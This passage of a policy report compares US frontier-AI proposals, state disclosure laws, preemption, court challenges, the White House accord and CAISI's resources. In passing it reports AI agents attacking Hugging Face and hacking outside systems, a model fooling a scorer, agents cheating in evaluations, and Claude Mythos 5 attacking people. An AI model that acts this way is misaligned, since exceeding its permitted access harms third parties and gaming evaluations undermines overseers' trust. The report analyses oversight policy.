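Under the Senate terms, the government would decide whether a model could be released, and the commerce secretary could start by asking for proof that the developer had taken reasonable steps. The testers' report would be evidence against the company but, as far as has been reported, would not automatically block the release. If officials did nothing by 1 June, the model would presumably be released. If they blocked it, the company could sue, and the outcome would depend heavily on how closely the judge examined the evidence. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

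Under Warner's bill, the developer decides whether to release the model. It has to give the NSA access by 11 May, the day after the testers report, and the agency then has three weeks to run its own tests and send guidance. If the developer disagrees with the guidance, it can still release the model on 1 June. It doesn't need to appeal because nobody has ordered it to do anything. The testers' finding has no legal force at any stage, though the NSA might repeat their tests.

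The table compares the main plans. "Not settled" means that the sponsors have left the question open or have not published an answer.

| Plan | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Before release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Government | Outside checkers, details not settled | Companies show their safety work, clearance not settled | Emergency authority |
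| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar (reported terms, September) | Congress sets a general duty of care | Not settled | Commerce secretary may ask for proof of reasonable steps | Government may block a release, and the company may sue |
| Cantwell (framework) | NIST | Government and independent experts | Independent audit must confirm compliance | No release without the audit, other powers not settled |
| Warner (bill text) | Risk board writes non-binding best practices | NSA, with infrastructure operators | 21 days' access for the NSA | None over a developer that gives access |
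| OpenAI (blueprint) | Developers write plans, CAISI sets standards for assessors | CAISI and certified private assessors | CAISI evaluation, unless it misses the deadline | None |
| Anthropic (leaked draft) | Not settled | Evaluators without a government licence | Not settled | A court, on proof of imminent catastrophic risk |

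## State laws, federal preemption and the courts

Frontier developers already have duties under the disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois, so any federal statute must specify what happens to them. The three laws differ mainly in how quickly a developer must report an incident and whether an outsider checks the developer's compliance.

### What the three states require

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It had larger penalties than the later law and would have required developers to take steps against other people's misuse of their models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, rejecting "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems in a message quoted by a California Assembly committee. Critics also objected to the bill's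 computation threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes the concern that such a threshold could miss smaller models that gained dangerous abilities through more efficient training.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, used their recommendations for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. New York and Illinois followed its model.

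| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027 |
| Yearly revenue that triggers the main duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
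| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Reportedly $3 million |

The Illinois penalty figure is less certain than the others because it comes from an article on a gadget news site, *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* (da Costa).

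#### Safety plans

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. The company decides what to write about each, so it could choose a very high threshold and still comply if it described the threshold honestly and kept to it.

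New York's text is slightly more demanding than California's. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subjects, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. New York therefore has a better argument against a vague plan.

California and New York also require a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer can set a different schedule by telling the state in writing, but in New York the state has to agree.

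John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends this approach in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Bailey thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to let developers write their own plans, but it does not explain why the states defined incidents so narrowly.

#### What developers have to report

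In California and New York, a loss of control or a theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If someone stole a copy of an entire frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no duty under these laws to report the theft.

SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force in July 2026, and it probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents injured no one. The law covers deception even when no one is injured, but its definition of deception is essentially the same as the FRONTIER Act's, so OpenAI could have argued that fooling a scorer fell outside it. The federal bill drops SB 53's injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control, which matters more in this case than whether a company has three days or fifteen to report.

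The public will learn little from the reports that companies file, because California and New York both exempt these reports from public-records laws. California will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. With so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep a company's identity secret.

#### Penalties and whistleblowers

A developer that filed one report 90 days late would owe California at most $1 million if a court treated the delay as a single violation. The maximum for the same delay under the FRONTIER Act would be $90 million. Small frontier developers must also report incidents, but the California and New York penalty clauses apply only to large developers.

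SB 53 does more for whistleblowers than the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which has no clause against retaliation. The California law bars developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks for telling the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger to the public. Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Engineers whose jobs do not involve safety must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

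#### What New York and Illinois add

New York will have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, each of them must file a statement that identifies its owners and contacts, and pay its share of the office's costs. The statement contains no information that officials could use to judge whether the model is safe, so the requirement is only slightly like a licence.

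Illinois adds a yearly audit, which advocates had also wanted in the two earlier laws. Developers there must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes stronger internal channels for whistleblowers and a ban on local AI rules. California similarly bars local rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks. Yet by passing their own laws, both states in practice oppose similar preemption by Congress.

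### Is there a patchwork?

People who want Congress to override state law usually say that companies cannot follow 50 sets of rules. The attorney general's memo in the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) quotes President Trump's warning that a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" would be especially hard on startups. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, similarly argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal statute will help only if it replaces state rules, based on experience with other digital technologies.

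*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that by 1 July 2026, more than half of the states had together enacted over 100 new AI laws that term. Only a few of these laws deal with frontier models, and the three main ones are nearly identical. OpenAI calls this process "reverse federalism", according to MultiState.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* reaches a similar conclusion about state AI laws in general. It reviewed laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found a growing consensus that Congress could use as a template.

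A developer can easily comply with the incident-reporting rules in all three laws at once. If it learns of an incident on 1 March 2027, its reports are due in New York and Illinois on 4 March and in California on 16 March, so it can send the same facts to all three by 4 March. To use invented figures, if all fifty states required this sort of paperwork and it cost $200,000 a year in each, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend $10 million a year, or 2% of its revenue.

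Audits could be much more expensive. If each of the 50 states required its own $5 million audit, the total would be $250 million, half of the same company's revenue. States could avoid this by accepting one another's audits, and Illinois has taken a step in that direction. According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois officials must designate federal rules that are at least as strict as the state's own on incident reports, risk mitigation and audits, so that a company can satisfy the state by following them.

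The argument about startups does not fit the frontier laws well, because they impose few duties on companies below the $500 million threshold. It fits California's AB 2013 better, because that law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of any size to publish summaries of the data used to train their public generative AI systems.

State AI laws also face a democratic objection, which similar wording across states would not resolve. Developers sell the same model everywhere, so the strictest state can end up setting policy for people who had no vote there. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told a House Judiciary subcommittee that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could hold back AI development for all Americans. The objection is fair when a state slows a model's release, but it is weaker against the current laws, which mostly give people in other states information they would not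 otherwise have.

### Three ways to combine federal and state law

Congress can override state AI laws entirely or only on specific subjects, or it can set a federal minimum that states may exceed. The effect on the public depends as much on the federal rules that replace state laws as on how many state laws disappear.

New York's 72-hour incident-reporting requirement is a good way to compare federal bills because they have handled it differently. The table includes the 2025 moratorium, which would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws and would have created no federal safety duties.

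| Design | Example | Does New York's 72-hour duty survive? | Federal duty in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full override | 2025 House moratorium | No, for ten years | None |
| Override of all laws on model development | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | No, for three years | Report within 15 days |
| Override of named subjects | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No | Report within 72 hours |
| Federal floor | FRONTIER Act revision, November 2026 | Yes, if it is stronger than the federal rule | Not yet clear |

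#### The June draft

The Great American AI Act draft would override state laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. States could still regulate how people use AI, and could still apply general laws such as those on consumer privacy and civil rights. Victims could still sue under the common law.

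According to *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier AI laws by copying their main duties into federal law, which state attorneys general could help enforce. Companies would have 15 days to report, as in California, rather than the 72 hours New York allows. The federal penalty for missing the deadline, up to $1 million a day, would be much higher than New York's.

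The draft would override California's training-data law without creating a federal equivalent for most developers. Trahan's office defends this as a way to spare startups and open-source developers.

The line between development and use could also cause disputes. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company releases a model, and the draft would preserve state laws on "activities which occur upon or after the deployment" of a model. California could argue that its reporting requirement survived, even though the draft's sponsors evidently meant to replace it.

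When the override expired, the state laws could take effect again alongside the federal ones. Trahan's office presents the deadline as a way to keep Congress engaged. The deadline would also give companies a reason to lobby for an extension, and states would have to decide whether to keep staff for laws they could not enforce.

#### The FRONTIER Act

According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*, the July bill would bar states from "imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers" in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the word "new" does not appear to exempt laws that states have already passed.

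New York would lose its incident-reporting rule but keep most of the protection it provides, because the federal rule would have the same deadline and cover more incidents. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue over violations. Federal law would replace Illinois's audit requirement with a yearly audit for large developers.

California's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive, because a ban on firing someone is hard to describe as a transparency rule, an audit or an incident report. A developer might argue that an employee's report to the attorney general does fall into one of those categories, so a sentence in the bill preserving state whistleblower laws would be worthwhile. An advantage of naming the subjects to be preempted is that states keep their laws on any subject Congress overlooked.

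The November revision would make the federal rules a minimum, so New York could keep its 72-hour deadline or shorten it to 24 hours, and Illinois could keep its audit requirement.

A court might struggle to decide which rule is stricter, though. A three-day deadline is clearly stricter than a fifteen-day one, but an Illinois audit that checks every clause of a company's plan is not clearly stricter or weaker than a federal evaluation of whether the plan is any good. Congress could avoid that question by preserving every state duty that a company can fulfil without breaking federal law.

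#### Deference that the states already offer

States can also avoid duplicate reporting themselves. California may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its incident-reporting rule if the federal version is at least as strict. A company that follows the designated federal rule does not have to report to California. New York has the same arrangement but requires a copy of each report. If the White House's demand for immediate incident disclosure became a detailed written rule, both states could accept it as a substitute without a vote in Congress.

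Under a little-noticed clause, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the Pentagon bought a model under a contract that forbade the developer to tell anyone else about incidents, the developer could claim that it did not have to report them to California. There can be good reasons to keep military incidents secret, but an administration that disliked SB 53 could use such contracts to weaken it.

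### Attempts to override state law since 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of most state AI laws. Senators tried to save the moratorium by linking it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Ted Cruz on a five-year version but soon withdrew her support. According to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*, she feared that the provision would let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She also did not trust Congress to legislate on new technology if the states were blocked from acting. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

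The 99 senators who voted against the moratorium clearly rejected it, but some may still support other forms of preemption. Cruz had supported the idea and voted to remove it after the deal collapsed. A senator could also consistently oppose a ban that put nothing in place of state law and support a federal statute that imposed real duties.

By November, Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass an override of state AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They considered adding it to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed the bill without it.

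In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal AI policy. He also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. The task force began work on 9 January 2026.

An executive order cannot cancel a state statute. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department would first have to refer the law to the task force, then the Justice Department would have to sue and a court would have to issue an injunction. Until then, companies have to obey the state law. The order could still discourage states from passing new AI laws, since a legislature may not want to risk a lawsuit or the loss of its broadband money.

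#### The Colorado case

On 24 April 2026, the Justice Department joined a suit that xAI had filed two weeks earlier against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems in hiring and other decisions. This was the department's first apparent attempt to invalidate a state AI law under this policy, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The Colorado law was the only state law that Trump's order had singled out, but the department did not tell Axios whether the case came from the Commerce Department's review.

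The Justice Department argues that Colorado's law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it would require developers to discriminate by race, sex and religion (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*, 2026). Colorado soon agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request for an injunction (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

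A news digest, *AI State Legislation*, reports a broader result, in which a magistrate judge's temporary order of 27 April froze all enforcement of the law. Under either account, the pause protected companies before any judge had decided whether the law was constitutional. The case is also a poor guide to how the frontier laws would fare in court, because they do not require developers to treat any group of people differently. A challenge to SB 53 would need other grounds, and the two most likely are its effect on other states and its requirement that companies publish information.

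### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have long read this as a limit on state laws even where Congress has passed no law, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Under it, a state may not favour its own businesses over outsiders or impose a burden on interstate commerce that is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits.

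The leading recent case on state laws with effects outside the state is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Because California imports nearly all the pork it eats, farmers in other states would pay most of the cost. The Supreme Court rejected the industry's challenge, and all nine justices agreed that a state law is not automatically invalid because it changes how companies behave elsewhere.

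*Ross* helps the states. New York's law will affect the whole country, because OpenAI cannot sensibly write one safety plan for New York and another for Ohio, but after that ruling a nationwide effect is not enough to strike the law down. New York also limits its act to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. California has a further advantage because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Much of the cost of SB 53 therefore falls on California companies, which makes it hard to accuse the state of shifting that cost onto outsiders.

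*Ross* left more room for a claim that the burden is excessive, since five justices thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers lost anyway, partly because one of those five, Amy Coney Barrett, thought judges could not weigh money against the moral benefit of treating pigs better.

AI laws would give judges a different comparison, because both the burden and the benefit could in principle be measured in dollars. Suppose the state's rules cost all developers together $50 million a year. The national benefit would match that cost if the rules cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by 1 in 2,000. If only a tenth of the damage would occur in California, the benefit to the state would match the cost only if the rules cut the chance by 1 in 200. Nobody can say whether publishing a safety plan reduces the chance by either amount. This uncertainty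 should help the state, because the challenger has to show that the burden is clearly excessive.

An Illinois audit requirement or a future state rule that delayed releases would be easier to attack than a reporting duty, because it would impose a greater burden. Congress could end the dispute by setting minimum federal standards and expressly allowing stronger state laws, because the dormant Commerce Clause restrains states only when Congress has not authorised their actions. For the same reason, a federal statute would not be vulnerable to this challenge.

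### Disclosure as compelled speech

Both would be vulnerable to challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Companies have some of the same protection as people. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that a law requiring a company to publish information about its products regulates the company's speech. The outcome of a challenge can depend on which of three tests a court uses.

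The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. The government may require a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. An intermediate test requires the law to advance a substantial interest directly, without regulating much more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny, which few laws pass, requires the government to have a compelling interest and use the narrowest means of serving it.

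#### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

xAI sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It claims that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*.

Judge Bernal concluded that AB 2013 probably compels only commercial speech, in an opinion quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The disclosures it requires help people choose between companies' models, much like a product label. But Lawfare points out that Bernal applied stricter review than courts have usually applied to disclosure rules. The judge also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

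xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Supporters of the law argue in a brief filed in *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026) that the court should apply the lenient *Zauderer* test. In July CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a ruling by the end of the year.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against an earlier California disclosure law, which made social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech, extremism and misinformation. AEI's *Transparently Unconstitutional* (2024) recounts that a unanimous panel found X Corp. would probably win its challenge because these subjects are "intensely debated". A company describing its policy on such a subject may have to take a position in a political argument.

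#### How the frontier laws would fare

AB 2013 mostly requires developers to disclose facts, such as where training data came from and whether it includes personal information. SB 53 also requires some factual disclosures, including a model's release date and the languages it supports. *Zauderer* should comfortably cover these. SB 53's requirement to publish a summary of the model's catastrophic risks is more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because people disagree sharply about those risks and a company that considers them science fiction could object to discussing them under its own name.

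California has a reasonable defense. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A developer can choose its own thresholds and explain why it thinks a danger is remote. It must describe its own conduct and test results, which are facts about the company even if the danger is disputed. A court that followed *X Corp.* closely might still find that the law compels opinion, since a framework has to explain how the developer decides what could be catastrophic.

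xAI's claim about trade secrets would be weaker against SB 53, because developers may redact them from published documents. They have to explain the reason for each redaction as far as they can and keep the full version for five years.

Legal experts told Transformer that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten current and future transparency laws. But if the judges objected only to AB 2013's wording, California could rewrite the law. If they decided that courts must use a stricter test whenever a company has to publish safety information, SB 53 would be vulnerable, and developers could use the same argument in New York and Illinois. Courts there would not have to follow the Ninth Circuit but would probably take its reasoning seriously.

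A ruling of that kind would also endanger much of the FRONTIER Act, which compels speech by requiring developers to publish frameworks, model reports and audit summaries. The First Amendment limits federal law as well as state law. Lawmakers who want both preemption and durable disclosure rules should therefore be careful about timing. If Congress displaced the state laws and a court then struck down the federal replacements, developers would be bound by neither. Congress could prevent this by providing that state duties revive whenever a court blocks the federal version, though a state duty with the same constitutional defect would not last long either.

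Oversight that doesn't require companies to publish information is less exposed to compelled-speech challenges. An order to stop using a model or a duty to let an evaluator into the building regulates conduct rather than speech. Confidential incident reports still involve compelled speech, but courts generally accept that regulated businesses must give regulators information. If the government lost the power to make companies publish, it could therefore still inspect them. Rival developers and outside scientists would lose the most, because they would have to rely on whatever officials and companies chose to release.

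## The White House, voluntary commitments and agency capacity

Without a federal statute on frontier AI, federal oversight consists of what the president can order officials to do and what the White House can persuade companies to accept. By December 2026, President Trump had issued an order on early access to models, obtained a signed accord from six companies and set up a task force to follow up on it. But the office that would have to test models and read reports was small and had no permanent leader.

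### From the Biden order to the June order

President Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to require companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for that requirement but did not cancel the voluntary commitments that companies had made to Biden. Apple had joined those commitments in July 2024, according to the White House.

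The administration then changed its position, which Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* attributes to new models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. But the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May 2026 because of concerns about American competitiveness. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the order Trump signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from the 90 days first proposed to 30.

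The official text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is narrower than its title suggests. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme even if it could help someone make a pathogen.

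The executive order counts its 30 days back from a model's planned release to "other trusted partners". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes the 30 days as coming before public release, which may be much later. The order also lets the government and the developer choose those partners together. This gives officials a voluntary role in deciding who gets a model first, and might help explain the unpublished approval decisions that CNBC reported in July. If a developer never plans to release a model, as with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, the 30 days never begin.

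Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the scheme, but Conner was still describing an unpublished framework in mid-October. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order voluntary in form but argues that it matters because of the institutions it builds, including the NSA's classified benchmarks. A later statute could use those benchmarks, which would save the new regulator some time.

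### The September accord

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. An order of the same day requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The White House now lists xAI's owner, SpaceX, as the participating company. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, had no executive among the six.

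Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
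3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The first layer is ambitious because it covers training as well as release. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act mostly require a company to describe how it handles internal risks, whereas the accord commits it to having controls.

The accord had no dates. The task force and the companies agreed on some at a 3 December meeting, which Stan reported along with the White House's list.

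| Deadline | Promise | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The company |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Anyone, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Anyone |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The company and its auditor |
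| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance | The board |

A company could meet all five commitments without making any model safer. It could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31, publish a vague timeline the same day and adopt a lenient standard in January. It could also skip the board meeting, since it promised only to aim for one.

The auditors are the biggest uncertainty. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, calls this part of the deal a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. She has an obvious interest in the answer, because Schellman sells accredited AI assessments. But the question is a good one, because the companies choose their own auditors, as factories did under Gujarat's old system, and no government licence distinguishes firms that understand evaluation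 awareness from those that usually check password policies.

#### What happens if a company breaks its word

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The accord creates no legal requirements or penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the signatories accepted that Congress or regulators might eventually write the measures into law, and that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

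The administration sounded tougher two weeks later, when Anthropic's visa-form incident led the task force to demand immediate reports and fixes. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare effort to exert more power over AI companies. The task force's leaders warned that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting that week, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and gave itself until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI.

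The most likely legal action against a company that breaks the accord would come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force. The FTC can sue companies for deceptive practices, so a developer that advertised its compliance while ignoring its promises would run some risk of a lawsuit. The accord's vague wording would help the developer defend itself. Ferguson would also have to accuse a company that the president had recently praised for policing itself.

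### Promises and conduct

The best evidence on whether companies keep such promises concerns their earlier commitments to Biden. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%, and only 17% for the security of model weights. These scores are a fair measure of what an outsider could confirm. Companies may well do more than they disclose, particularly about security, so the scores may understate what they do by an unknown amount.

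OpenAI's later record is a reason not to rely on a good disclosure score. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

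Anthropic has gone further than the accord asks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

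The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The estimate depends on a model of AI progress that nobody can test in advance, but the small number is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and the delay does not bind its rivals. One company's pause does very little to slow the industry, though the extra weeks may still help Anthropic's security staff a lot.

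Speed is one large advantage of voluntary measures. The six companies promised to hire auditors within about three months of signing the accord, while the FRONTIER Act would give large developers a year. The companies' arrangements with METR and Apollo Research also began before any federal law required them. The government has therefore learned more by now than it would have by waiting for a perfect statute.

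The claim that voluntary measures are enough is much harder to defend. It requires companies to keep their promises even when doing so is expensive, which Anthropic has done for at least six weeks. It also requires outsiders to notice when companies break their promises, which is doubtful even for companies that mean well, given how long OpenAI took to notice its own agents. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance still prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. That preference would be easier to justify if the government had a strong team of its own to check what the companies tell it.

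### Whether CAISI could do the work

CAISI is the obvious candidate for that team, but in November 2026 it still had no permanent director. Chris Fall took the job in April and resigned after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

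#### Money and staff

Estimates of the centre's budget differ. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at $15 million, which it considers too little for the centre's existing tasks. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post on Granted AI's company blog and a weaker source, gives $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, unchanged since 2024. The post's headline figure of $55 million includes other AI work at NIST.

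ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the centre tiny. If a skilled employee costs $300,000 a year including overheads, $15 million would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing. By comparison, Anthropic's partnership with Accenture would spend an average of at least $400 million a year on evaluation.

Representative Obernolte thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told him at a hearing in January 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. Obernolte's figure is about seven times the centre's budget. That is a small sum for Congress, but an office that needs rare specialists would find it difficult to grow that fast.

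#### Authority and independence

No statute establishes CAISI, so a commerce secretary can reorganise the centre or change its mission. Obernolte has sponsored a bill to establish it in law. CAISI cannot require developers to provide a model. Its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, limits it to voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list does not include loss of control, although the centre has published research on how agents cheat in evaluations. Its duties also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which is in tension with its job of finding faults in that technology.

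Control has moved towards the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move there and report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. ABC News reported in November that staff were answering to the White House, which had raised concerns about their independence. The move has a practical benefit, since testers who work beside senior officials can warn them quickly. But an unwelcome finding about a company would first reach the people who negotiate with that company.

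The public may not hear about such findings at all. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its results on frontier models. His letter does not show that the reports were true (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), but by November ABC News was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so either the centre finished it just before the stop or the stop has exceptions.

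#### The British comparison

The UK AI Security Institute shows what a better-funded testing body can do without much legal power. In 2025 it advertised an annual budget of £66 million (more than $80 million) and over 100 technical staff. Like CAISI, it has relied on developers' cooperation for early access to models.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million to $15 million | £66 million (2025) |
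| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Who supervises it | Commerce Department, with staff reporting to the White House | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Publication in late 2026 | Reportedly stopped | Detailed reports, including on its own failed test |

The British institute is also part of a government department, so its independence depends on ministers. But it has enough researchers to rebuild an incident in simulation and explain it in public, as it did after Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people. Its size did not prevent the set-up errors behind that incident, and a new American office hiring in a hurry could easily make similar ones.

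#### The work in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give its new office 180 days to write the main regulations. The office would also need at least four working systems: registration for large developers, a way to receive incident reports, a confidential channel for the public and a licensing process for evaluators.

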